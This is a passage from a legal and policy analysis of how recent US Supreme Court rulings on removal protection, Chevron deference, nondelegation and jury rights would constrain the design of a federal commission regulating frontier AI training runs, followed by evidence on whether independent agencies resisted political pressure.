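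Thomas and Barrett both thought the comparison weak. The early banks were corporations without governmental powers, while the Federal Reserve's board can write rules for commercial banks, fine them up to $1 million a day for some reporting violations, and ban individuals from working in banking. Thomas adds that the Federal Reserve's designers modeled it on the German central bank and ridiculed the American tradition. Barrett saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, where the same Court had said that an agency acting against private parties exercises executive power without exception. Thomas and Barrett have the stronger argument on consistency, because Roberts acknowledges that the Federal Reserve is more powerful than its predecessors but does not explain why the rule applied to the FTC does not cover the Federal Reserve's power to punish banks.

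The Court could in principle extend an inconsistent exception, and a supporter of an AI commission might hope to qualify for this one by copying the Federal Reserve's design. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and it sets its own budget without needing money from Congress. But Roberts mentions the budget and the role of the private regional banks in working out how much "cause" the statute requires. He relies on the First and Second Banks to decide whether the Constitution allows the protection at all. Long terms and self-funding would not make an AI commission's removal protection valid, though they would make the commission more independent in practice if the protection were valid. The Court struck down the protection for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's director even though the bureau also drew its money from outside the annual budget process.

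Copying the rest of the Federal Reserve's structure would cause a different problem, because the AI equivalent would give the companies that run large data centres a vote on the compute threshold. Commercial banks own the regional Federal Reserve Banks, and representatives of the regional banks vote on monetary policy.

An AI commission would therefore need historical precedents of its own, and there are no obvious ones. The closest founding-era counterpart to a model evaluator may be the Mint Board of 1792, which checked the quality of the new national coinage. The dissenters in *Slaughter* cited it as an early semi-independent agency. Roberts replied, as he did about the debt commission, that the President could fire most of the members and drop the Chief Justice from the board. If this history is relevant to AI, it supports the President's power to remove commissioners.

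Supporters could instead argue from the principle behind the central bank's exception. A President who wants good economic news before an election may be as tempted to let a risky training run continue as to demand lower interest rates, and Roberts said that the constitutional tradition is not "trapped in amber". This is a reasonable policy argument, but to accept it as a constitutional one, the Court would have to extend a principle about money to a field with no comparable tradition. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined both majorities, worried in *Cook* about turmoil in the world economy if the bank's status became uncertain, but he gave most constitutional weight to the long history of independent central banking. The administration also accepted that history, but it would be unlikely to make the same concession for an AI regulator.

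Congress also could not rely on the decision to protect AI oversight by placing it inside the Federal Reserve. Roberts writes in a footnote that the decision does not cover new regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy", and licensing training runs would have almost nothing to do with monetary policy.

The votes are discouraging too. The three Justices who dissented in *Slaughter* would probably accept removal protection for an AI commission, but it would need two more votes. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, and neither has suggested that the exception extends beyond central banking. Barrett asked whether history might support other exceptions and noted that the Court had not said. Law firms have read the exception narrowly. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026) attributes it to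 the Fed's singular role in monetary policy, and Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) calls it narrow.

### An office that only investigates and informs

A more promising design is a commission that cannot issue orders. Roberts says that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions, as long as it does not "foist those agencies upon the President". That would cover a body that only tested frontier models and reported its findings to Congress.

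*Buckley* shows roughly where the limit lies. Congressional leaders originally chose four of the Federal Election Commission's six voting members. The Court held that a commission chosen this way could not write binding rules or bring lawsuits, because Congress cannot appoint the people who do those jobs. But it could keep gathering and publishing information, since Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees. The case was about who may appoint officials, but Roberts now uses the same distinction to decide whom the President must be able to fire.

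The obvious model is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which belongs to Congress and audits how the rest of the government spends money. The President cannot fire its head, the Comptroller General. Congress can remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution, but only for one of five stated causes and after notice and a hearing. A joint resolution normally needs the President's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so neither branch can easily remove the Comptroller General alone. An AI evaluation office set up the same way would be better protected from the White House than any commission in the executive branch can now be.

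*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits what an official with that protection can do. A federal deficit-reduction law had the Comptroller General calculate spending cuts, which the President then had to order. The Court held that this was executive work, because the Comptroller General had to interpret the law and his figures bound the President. It ruled that an official whom Congress could remove could not do that work.

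A compute threshold would raise the same problem. An evaluation office could recommend that Congress lower the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, and Congress could vote on it. But if the statute made the office's recommendations automatically binding, the office would be doing what the Comptroller General did in 1986. For the same reason, the law could not let a "dangerous" rating from the office automatically block a model's release. The official who decides on licences could consider the rating but would have to be free to disagree with it.

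Advice can still make a decision harder to manipulate. Suppose the office published a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the Commerce Secretary approved its release the next day. Congress, journalists and rival companies would know that the Secretary had overruled the testers, and the Secretary would have to explain why. If the Secretary's own staff did the testing, the finding might never become public.

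Such an office would find it harder to get access to the models. Developers might cooperate to gain credibility, but a company with a lot to hide would have little reason to. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, and *Buckley* suggests that Congress could give its own evaluation office a similar power. If a developer refused to comply, the office could not decide on its own to sue on behalf of the United States. It would need help from the Justice Department, which the President controls, or from Congress, whose own procedures for enforcing subpoenas are slow and political. A President could therefore shield a favoured company by having the department decline to act.

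The office would also depend on Congress for its budget. If one party held the White House and both chambers, its leaders could deny the office the money it needs without firing anyone.

Congress could instead place a commission that only provides information in the executive branch and give its members for-cause protection, but that is riskier. Sotomayor names the Chemical Safety Board as another agency that *Slaughter* will probably bring under the President's control. The board investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone. The majority did not discuss the board, which might qualify as a body that mainly informs. But if protection for a board with so little power is in doubt, an AI commission would be safer as part of Congress.

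### A specialised AI court

The Court also left open the status of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, where taxpayers contest the government's tax demands. Congress created these courts outside Article III, the part of the Constitution that gives ordinary federal judges life tenure. Tax Court judges serve fixed terms, and under the statute the President can remove them only for cause, after notice and a public hearing. The administration told the Supreme Court that such courts raise a "different set of questions".

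A similar court could do part of an AI commission's work. An official whom the President can fire would propose a fine or a long halt, and independent judges would decide whether the evidence justified it. The court could also hear developers' appeals, which the Romney bill would have sent to the Secretary of Commerce.

It is uncertain whether the judges' protection would survive. Roberts counts the FTC's in-house adjudication as executive. Sotomayor asks why the Tax Court should be any different, since under the Court's earlier cases an agency that decides disputes is still using executive power, and the majority does not answer. In a footnote, Roberts distinguishes local judges in the District of Columbia, who use the District's judicial power, but that explanation depends on Congress's authority over a particular territory and would not apply to a national AI court.

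Members of the two labour boards that Trump purged in 2025 also argued in *Slaughter* that their agencies resemble courts. The Court's interim order in *Wilcox* counts against that argument. An AI court would have a better chance of fitting an exception if it only decided cases that others brought. If its judges also wrote the rules on training runs, or chose which developers to investigate, they would resemble FTC commissioners.

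Because of that restriction, the court would protect developers from an abusive regulator better than it would protect the public from a lenient one. Judges cannot act until someone files a case. A developer that the White House was trying to punish would file one, and the court could help it. But if the President's officials gave a favoured company a licence it did not deserve, or quietly ignored a dangerous training run, the company would have no reason to complain. Congress could let competitors or members of the public sue, but they would need to know about the training run and show that it harmed them.

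### Officials below the commissioners

Congress could also accept presidential control of the commissioners but protect their staff from removal. *Slaughter* did not overrule the 1886 precedent that lets Congress restrict the removal of inferior officers appointed by a department head. Most staff are ordinary employees rather than officers, and the civil-service laws protect them.

*Slaughter* may even help job protections for such staff satisfy the *Free Enterprise Fund* rule against two layers of removal protection. If the President can fire AI commissioners at will, a protected chief evaluator beneath them has only one layer. The President could order the commissioners to dismiss an evaluator who neglected the job, and could replace any commissioners who refused.

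The majority's reasoning suggests otherwise, as the dissenters warned. Jones Day concludes that the decision does not directly address inferior officers and civil servants but makes it possible to argue that the President may remove them too. The 1886 precedent binds the lower courts for now, but it is much harder to predict how long the Supreme Court will keep it.

A protected chief evaluator would also have to remain an inferior officer, which means that someone above the evaluator must supervise the work. If Congress barred the commissioners from changing the evaluator's verdicts, a court might well decide that the evaluator was a principal officer, whom the President must be able to fire. The evaluator would also have to stay out of policymaking, under the limits that *Seila Law* put on the exception. A statute that required the evaluator to run set tests and publish the scores would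 meet those limits much better than one that let the evaluator decide how much risk was acceptable. The commissioners could then overrule the evaluator's conclusion from the scores, but the scores would already be public.

The protection also depends on the body that enforces it. By statute, an agency can remove an administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency, only if the Merit Systems Protection Board first finds good cause. The President has already dismissed a member of that board, with the Supreme Court's permission. An AI evaluator whose job depended on the board's findings could not count on the board being very independent, so Congress might do better to send the dispute directly to a court.

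A pending case may clarify how far the President's removal power extends to lower-ranking officials. According to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026), a federal appeals court was due to consider Trump's effort to fire two immigration judges in autumn 2026, which could have significant implications for federal workers. Immigration judges decide deportation cases, but they work inside the Justice Department, not in a separate court. A broad ruling for the President would make it harder to protect an AI evaluator or a judge within an AI agency from removal. A ruling for the judges would strengthen the argument that Congress can still protect people who apply technical or legal standards to individual cases, even when the President can fire the head of their agency at will.

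## How much could a commission decide without Chevron deference?

Removal protection limits the President's control over a commission. Deference, the weight that judges give to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, helps the commission's decisions survive in court. A commission can have either without the other. Even commissioners with complete job security might lose every lawsuit. The Supreme Court cut back deference two years before it ended the commissioners' removal protection, so a frontier AI commission would now start with less of both.

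### From Chevron to Loper Bright

For forty years, judges followed a two-step test from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Environmental Protection Agency had allowed states to treat all the polluting equipment at an industrial site as a single source. The Court had to decide whether the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act permitted this.

At Chevron's first step, a court asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If so, the agency had to follow Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court moved to the second step and had to accept any "permissible" reading the agency offered, even one the judges would not have chosen. The Supreme Court later justified this by presuming that when Congress leaves a gap, it wants the agency to fill it. An agency could reverse its own reading and still get the same deference.

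The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute about a fisheries rule. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six Justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how agencies act and how courts review them. The APA requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". Roberts reasoned that even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, and that finding it is a judge's job. He applied this to technical statutes too, reasoning that many ambiguities are accidental and that an accidental ambiguity, even in a technical statute, does not show that Congress wanted the agency to have the final word.

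Agencies can still persuade judges to adopt their reading of the law. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), judges give that reading more weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. The APA also still requires judges to review agencies' factual findings and policy choices deferentially, but not their interpretations of the law.

Most importantly for an AI bill, Congress can deliberately give an agency discretion. Roberts gives the example of a law on defects in nuclear facilities, which leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define a "substantial safety hazard" by regulation. Other statutes let an agency "fill up the details" of a scheme, or give it leeway through a flexible word such as "reasonable". In these cases the court decides how far the discretion extends and checks that the agency stayed within it and gave good reasons.

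### A threshold of 10^26 operations, reviewed three ways

Suppose Congress creates a commission to license "frontier training runs" and does not define the term. The commission issues a rule covering every run above 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations sues, arguing that the run is not a "frontier" run because its model will be well behind the leading ones.

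Under *Chevron* the commission would probably have won easily. Because the statute contains no number, the court would have gone straight to the second step, asking whether 10^26 was a permissible choice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the European Union's figure as 10^25 and describes thresholds in general as imperfect, because most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a sharp line. A court could have accepted either figure. The commission would probably also have won if it had later switched figures and explained why.

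Today a court would decide for itself what "frontier" means. The word's ordinary meaning does not include a number, so the parties would argue about the concept. The developer would say that the frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time, and that a fixed number catches models that have fallen behind. The commission would reply that Congress was worried about dangerous capabilities, and that a dangerous model does not become safe when a rival builds a stronger one. Both readings are reasonable, so under *Chevron* the court would have deferred to the commission's. Now the court has to choose between them.

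If the court adopts the commission's reading, the 10^26 threshold is fairly likely to survive, because whether training runs above it tend to produce dangerous models is mostly a question of fact and policy. If it adopts the developer's reading, it will set the rule aside, and the commission will have to find a measure that tracks the leading models.

The *Skidmore* factors would help the commission only modestly. Judges might give some weight to a first rule issued soon after the statute, but they also value consistency, and a compute threshold is useful only if the commission keeps revising it.

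The term "training run" would also cause problems. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing ones, expand a model, or spend unusually large amounts of compute on inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, so the commission could plausibly count it as a training run, and courts would probably have accepted that reading under *Chevron*. Inference is much harder to describe as a training run, with or without deference.

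Congress could avoid most of this litigation with an express delegation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common arrangement in which the statute contains a basic definition and the agency issues a more detailed one that it can update. Van Arsdale and Frazier likewise point out that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term further. For the compute threshold, the clause might read:

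> "Frontier training run" means a training run that uses more computing operations than a threshold the Commission sets by rule. The threshold is 10^26 until the Commission changes it. The Commission shall review the threshold every year and may raise or lower it, so that this Act covers the runs most likely to produce models capable of causing mass casualties or disabling critical infrastructure. In setting the threshold, the Commission shall consider the tested capabilities of existing models, improvements in algorithms, the compute that developers use on a model after its initial training, and the cost of compliance. The Commission may by rule define "training run" and "computing operations" for this purpose.

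The words "the number the Commission sets by rule" are decisive because they make setting the threshold the commission's job. A developer could no longer win by offering a better definition of "frontier". It would have to show that the commission ignored one of the four considerations, had no evidence for its choice or pursued some other goal. The last sentence gives the commission the same authority over fine-tuning, though a court would probably still reject a definition of "training run" broad enough to cover all inference. If Congress wants to regulate inference, it should say so separately.

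The words "raise or lower" matter because there are good reasons to move the threshold in either direction. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the threshold is supposed to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. But better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same compute, which is a reason to lower it. A commission that could only "adjust the threshold for growth in computing" might be unable to respond to a breakthrough in algorithmic efficiency.

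### How often agencies have won since 2024

The best figures so far suggest that this kind of drafting helps. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Agencies won 52 (57%). A win here means that the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, although in a few cases it struck the rule down for another reason. Earlier studies put the win rate under *Chevron* above 70%, and one from 2017 put it at 77.4%.

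The average hides large differences between types of case:

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

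A new AI commission would have no earlier rulings to rely on. If Congress gave it only vague wording, its cases would mostly fall in the second and fourth rows, where agencies won 31 of 68 cases, or 46%. If Congress expressly delegated authority to it, they would mostly fall in the third row. *Skidmore* made little difference. Judges considered it in 15 of the 49 cases in the fourth row, and agencies won eight of those.

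These numbers probably exaggerate how much the wording matters. Eighteen cases is a small sample, and a judge who already favours the agency can rule for it by finding that the statute gave it discretion. According to Goodwin and Holm, courts could have read several terms, such as "crime of child abuse", as giving discretion but did not. A clause that names the commission and tells it to set a number leaves a judge much less room to deny it discretion. By contrast, a lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* warned that a general power to make rules will not be enough for deference.

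Comparing win rates across decades is also risky. When the law changes, agencies may write more cautious rules and companies may bring weaker challenges, so the rate can stay the same even if judges have become much stricter. *Deference Realities* (2026), which uses language models to analyse about 500,000 published appellate and Supreme Court cases, warns that many problems can undermine simple conclusions from win rates, but argues that the rates are more informative than they may first appear.

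Government lawyers see less change than Goodwin and Holm do. At the panel Thomson Reuters covered, a Justice Department official said agencies' win rates had been "pretty consistent" so far. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reported a similar claim in January, that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The department defends agencies in court, so it has a reason to emphasise their successes.

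The dispute over what the 57% means is partly political. Goodwin and Holm's report for the Center for Progressive Reform advises agencies and advocates on how to argue these cases. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) accepts and welcomes the drop, arguing that *Chevron* had encouraged agencies to exceed their statutes. It also objects that *Loper Bright* did not require judges to ask first whether a statute is ambiguous. If so, the second and fourth rows of the table describe much the same analysis, and their combined rate is the better guide for a commission with a vague statute.

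An agency's success in court also depends on which judges hear its cases. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* found that the National Labor Relations Board won 62% of its cases before panels made up only of Republican appointees, nearly 30% below its rate before panels of only Democratic appointees. An AI commission could face the same divide, although AI regulation does not yet split the parties as clearly as labour law does.

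### Major questions and nondelegation

Two further doctrines limit what an agency can do even where the agency's reading of a statute looks plausible. Under the major questions doctrine, a court hesitates to accept that Congress gave an agency a power of vast economic or political importance. The agency must point to "clear congressional authorization", a phrase the Supreme Court used in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

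This doctrine mainly threatens officials who stretch old laws to cover AI. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that no existing agency has specific and exclusive authority to regulate AI capabilities. If Congress passed nothing and BIS tried to license domestic training runs under its export-control powers, a developer would have a strong objection. A new statute that plainly required a licence for large runs would remove most of that objection. The commission would still be open to challenge if it acted at the limits of the statute, for instance by using its power over training runs to decide where companies may build data centres.

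The major questions doctrine may be weakening. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court Justices held that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not let the President impose tariffs, but only three of them relied on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Ronald Levin concludes that the doctrine may prove less significant than it had seemed. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, most of the Court now seems to favour Justice Barrett's milder version, under which judges ask how a reasonable reader would understand the statute in context.

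An agency that stretched an old law would not be safe even if the major questions doctrine were weaker, because the President lost the tariff case on ordinary statutory interpretation too. The three Justices who did rely on the doctrine refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. An administration therefore could not count on gaining power over AI training by citing national security under a vague statute.

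A majority in the ruling held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. An AI bill that lets a commission "regulate" training runs would therefore probably need to give it separate, explicit authority to raise revenue by charging developers for each unit of compute.

Even when a statute clearly gives an agency a power, the nondelegation doctrine limits how much of its lawmaking Congress may give away. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers argued that the communications regulator could not collect money from phone companies for a subsidy fund unless Congress capped the amount. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that Congress must set a general policy and clear boundaries on the agency's authority but need not set a numerical cap.

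The law in that case is a useful model for a compute threshold. It describes the subsidised service as "an evolving level" that the regulator must establish periodically as technology advances. It also lists what the regulator must consider each time, including whether the service is essential to public safety and whether most households already buy it. The AI clause above similarly states a purpose, requires the number to be reviewed and lists what must be considered. A bare power to set "any threshold the Commission thinks fit" would be the strongest possible delegation under *Loper Bright*, but it would also be the most likely to fail this test.

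The more power Congress gives an agency, the more guidance it must provide. The Supreme Court contrasted rules that affect the whole economy with the definition of a country grain elevator. Lower courts will probably develop this idea of proportionality, according to another post on Notice & Comment. A threshold that only triggered a duty to report would need little guidance, while one that decided who could train a model at all would need more. Under the existing test, the Court has almost always found Congress's guidance sufficient. But Justice Gorsuch, who dissented in *Consumers' Research*, wants the Court to apply both doctrines more strictly now that the President controls the agencies.

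### Fines and the right to a jury

A commission also needs a way to punish developers who ignore its rules, and the Seventh Amendment right to a jury limits how it can do this. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own hearings. The Court reasoned that people traditionally had a right to a jury when they faced penalties meant to punish, and that securities fraud closely resembles ordinary fraud.

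The Court explained two years later how an agency can still issue fines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million, and fined other carriers too, over their handling of customers' location data. The carriers cited *Jarkesy* to challenge the procedure, but the Court upheld it 8–1 on June 4, 2026, because the orders are not binding. A company may refuse to pay. The Justice Department then has five years to sue, and it must prove the whole case again to a jury, which owes the FCC's findings no deference. Until the government wins, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings.

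An AI commission could copy this system, but its fines would then be more like accusations than punishments. A developer with good lawyers and a valuable model might wait rather than pay. The commission could not refuse the developer's next licence just because the fine was unpaid, though it might still be able to consider the conduct that led to the fine.

Licensing decisions would probably be a stronger tool than fines. Courts without juries historically issued orders such as injunctions, so an order to halt a training run raises much less of a jury problem than a fine. Penalties for illegal chip exports may also be safer than penalties for domestic training, because the Court has traditionally let officials decide foreign commerce cases without a jury.

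Congress could also let a developer choose between a hearing at the commission and a trial in federal court, which the Congressional Research Service thinks the AT&T ruling arguably supports. It could authorize the commission to bring its own lawsuits, so that cases would not depend on the Justice Department's priorities. Before *Slaughter*, that power would have given the commission real independence in enforcement. Now the President can fire the commissioners as well as the Attorney General, so it would mainly change which of the President's subordinates decides whether to sue.

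### A commission that answers to the President in court

*Loper Bright* makes presidential control somewhat less dangerous. Under *Chevron*, each new President could have had the commissioners adopt a new reading of "frontier", and courts would have had to accept any permissible one. Now, once a court has settled what the word means, the next President's commissioners have to follow that meaning. Commissioners who adopted a new reading on White House instructions would also find it harder to persuade a court, since under *Skidmore* courts give more weight to readings that are consistent and carefully reasoned. Goodwin and Holm's cases all came before *Slaughter*, and judges may become more sceptical of claims to expertise from agencies whose leaders the President can dismiss.

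An express delegation gives up much of that protection. Under the clause above, the White House could press the commissioners to raise the threshold above a favoured company's next run, or to lower it to catch a company the President disliked. A court would demand reasons connected to the four considerations, which do not include the President's wishes. But commissioners can usually find defensible reasons for a threshold, especially when the evidence on risk is as uncertain as it is for AI, and judges review such choices deferentially.

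Congress could narrow the clause by barring the commission from moving the threshold by more than a factor of ten in one rule, requiring it to publish the test results it relied on, and forbidding exemptions for individual companies. Each restriction would also slow an honest commission, which might need to act quickly if a new algorithm made small training runs dangerous. Fixing the threshold at 10^26 in the statute would prevent both the President and judges from influencing it, but only Congress could then correct it.

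A bounded delegation still seems the best choice for a compute threshold, because any fixed number will soon be out of date and a vague word would leave judges to settle a technical question case by case. In 2023, supporters of a commission could have asked for wide discretion, assuming that independent experts would use it. They now have to draft the same clause for commissioners who may lose their jobs if they choose a number the President dislikes.

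## Did independent commissions resist political and industry pressure?

For some 90 years after *Humphrey's Executor*, for-cause protection limited Presidents' power to remove commissioners, so researchers could study its effects. Sceptics say that the commissions' independence was partly an illusion, or that it only moved control from the White House to Congress. Defenders reply that the protection slowed Presidents down and kept them out of individual decisions. The evidence supports the defenders on delay and, less firmly, on direct White House influence. It supports the sceptics on expertise and on policies that divide the parties, and it gives little reason to think that job security limited industry influence.

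### How long a President had to wait

*Not-So-Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis, 2008) measured how long each President from Warren Harding to George W. Bush took to get a majority from his own party on twelve regulatory commissions, including the FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The average was nine or ten months. A President who followed someone from the same party needed only one or two months, but one who took over from the other party needed 13 or 14. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush waited 20 months on average, and Jimmy Carter never got a majority on the NRC.

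Commissioners from the losing party caused some of this delay by staying longer. After the White House changed parties, they left about four and a half months before their terms ended, on average, while members of the new President's party left eleven months early. From the mid-1970s onward, the Senate also took longer to confirm nominees.

Presidents needed much longer, 26 months on average, to appoint a majority of the members themselves. The shorter wait for a party majority matters more if commissioners vote with their party rather than with the President who chose them. Devins and Lewis cite a study by Daniel Ho of about 100,000 votes at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) between 1965 and 2006. A commissioner's party strongly predicted these votes, even after Ho accounted for the appointing President's party. The shorter wait therefore probably mattered more, at least at the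 FCC.

How commissions behaved once the President's party had its majority is less certain. Devins and Lewis argue that commissions have followed the President more closely since Ronald Reagan's time because each party has become more united, but they call this conclusion "more impressionistic" than the rest of their article. One of their examples is the National Labor Relations Board, which ruled against employers about 80% of the time under Reagan's three predecessors and about half the time under Reagan's appointees. The cases before the board may also have changed in those years.

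Still, a year is a quarter of a presidential term, and at-will removal lets a president avoid that wait. When President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, Republicans immediately had sole control.

Party caps might also fail if a President filled the other party's seats with people who agreed with him. Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested this on 578 appointees to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They estimated each appointee's ideology from campaign donations, on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). The average gap between appointees from the President's party and those from the other party was 0.8 under Carter and 1.9 under Obama. From 2000 onward, Democrats appointed by Republican Presidents had almost the same views as Democrats appointed by Democratic Presidents, and the pattern for Republicans was similar.

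The trend is clear, although the Carter figure rests on only 20 people and a fifth of all appointees had no usable donation record. But Feinstein and Hemel measured who sat on the commissions, which does not show that the commissions made better decisions.

The two studies disagree about why Presidents began to appoint real opponents. Devins and Lewis credit senators, who could hold up the President's nominees until he accepted their choice for another seat. Feinstein and Hemel found no wider gap when the other party controlled the Senate. They think Presidents ran out of qualified people in the other party who shared their views. Their test doesn't rule out Senate bargaining, because for most of the period a minority of senators could also hold up nominees.

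Feinstein and Hemel also point out that a party cap can help a new President. The outgoing party can have at most a bare majority, so the new President may need to replace only one of its members to take control.

### Influence from the White House and Congress

Some agencies that people call independent had no explicit removal protection in their statutes. *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013) checked the statutes of 81 federal agencies for seven features, including removal protection, fixed terms and party balance. Only 23 had a removal clause, and the SEC and the FCC were not among them. No single feature was common to every agency that people call independent, so Datla and Revesz place agencies on a spectrum of independence.

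The scholars whom Datla and Revesz cite disagree about how Presidents and commissioners behaved in practice. The law professor Rachel Barkow argues that a removal clause gives an agency head more confidence to resist the President. Marshall Breger and Gary Edles found that commissioners generally resigned when a President asked them to, or didn't contest their dismissal.

For *The Independent Agency Myth*, Devins and Lewis (2023) surveyed 5,330 senior federal officials, both political appointees and career executives, in 2014 and 2020. Among other things, they asked how much influence various groups had over policy at the official's agency, from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal).

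| Average influence over policy | Executive agencies | Independent agencies |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2014 | 2.93 | 1.82 |
| White House, 2020 | 3.05 | 2.19 |
| Congressional committees, 2014 | 2.63 | 2.43 |
| Congressional committees, 2020 | 2.89 | 2.66 |

The White House figures support the defenders. Devins and Lewis are more sceptical, because officials may not notice presidential influence that comes through appointees. Political appointees had as much say in independent agencies as in executive ones, and even more in the major commissions. This is a good reason to be cautious about the White House figures. But a President who can influence a commission only by choosing its members has less control than one who can also threaten to remove them.

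Comparing the survey with Datla and Revesz's list suggests that the removal clause itself mattered, but the evidence is weak. Of the twelve commissions that Devins and Lewis class as major, seven had an explicit clause, and in 2014 none of the seven reported more White House influence than the average independent agency. Two of the five without a clause did, the FCC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). However, both regulate subjects on which the parties disagree sharply, and the other three commissions without a clause were not above the average.

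The survey also counts against the claim, which Chief Justice Roberts repeated in *Slaughter*, that removal protection only moved control to Congress. Congressional committees had slightly less influence over independent agencies than over executive agencies. They still had more influence over independent agencies than the White House did, because the White House had much less influence over those agencies than over executive ones.

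Members of Congress sometimes treat commissions as their own. Jamison (2026), in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, describes legislators who tell agency leaders, "You belong to us." More recently, however, Congress has largely gone along with presidential control, as Devins (2026) argues in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*. Devins also argues that political will matters more than agency design or the Court's removal rulings.

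The sceptics have the better case on expertise. Devins and Lewis had officials rate the skills of staff at other agencies they knew. Independent agencies scored significantly lower than executive ones in 2014, but the two groups did not differ significantly in 2020. The NRC, the Federal Reserve and the FTC were among the best-rated independent agencies in 2014, but the major commissions as a group did not score significantly better than executive agencies. A frontier AI commission would have to attract engineers with something other than independence, such as higher pay.

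Job security also did little to keep policy stable on divisive subjects. On a scale of 0 to 3, officials at major commissions rated the change in their agency's agenda after Trump's first election at 1.67, compared with 1.95 at executive agencies, but the difference was not statistically significant. The FCC and the EEOC were in the top third of all agencies for change. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, changed little, but so did the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a technical agency inside a cabinet department. An AI commission's stability might therefore depend mostly on whether AI safety became a partisan issue.

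These are officials' impressions, and only 24% of those invited in 2014 and 11% in 2020 responded. The "independent" group is also very mixed, including both Amtrak and the National Endowment for the Arts. A more basic problem is that Congress tended to create independent agencies when it distrusted the President. If it gave them the subjects most exposed to political pressure, a commission that did no better than a cabinet department may still have done better than a department would have with the same job.

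Commissions' steadiness may come partly from their staff. Feinstein and Wood (2023) found in *Divided Agencies* that civil servants tend to be more moderate than the appointees above them and can steady an agency when control passes from one party to the other. But civil-service protection covers staff in executive agencies as well as in commissions.

### Evidence from Europe and central banks

European countries regulate many of the same industries under different statutes, so researchers can compare regulators' legal independence with their independence in practice. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied regulators in seven sectors, from energy to food safety, in 17 Western European countries. They scored each agency's legal independence, then estimated its actual independence using two measures from research on central banks: how long its chief executives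 stayed in the job, and how often a new one arrived within six months of a change of government.

Agencies with more legal independence had more actual independence. Actual independence also depended on how firmly the rule of law was established in the country and how many political actors had to agree before the government could act. This fits the argument in *The independence of regulatory authorities* that statutes shape an agency's autonomy without fully determining it.

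Hanretty and Koop's result is the best evidence that legal protection works, but they measured chief executives' survival in office. A chief executive who did whatever ministers wanted might keep the job for many years and look very independent by that measure. Hanretty and Koop also note that independence improves results only if it changes an agency's decisions and the new decisions are better. Central banks are easier to judge because economists can compare inflation rates. An AI regulator has no comparable measure, since a year without a disaster might mean that it had done well or that the risk had been small.

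The finding about political actors suggests why the change in American law matters. A President who can fire commissioners can punish a commission without the help from Congress that was usually needed when they had for-cause protection.

Politicians may still hold back if voters would object. *Biased politicians and independent agencies* finds in a formal model that voters who cannot judge a reform assume it serves the politicians who propose it, and punish them for it. Such restraint might help explain why the SEC kept its independence for so long without a removal clause. It would protect a new AI commission only if enough voters noticed what the President was doing.

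### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

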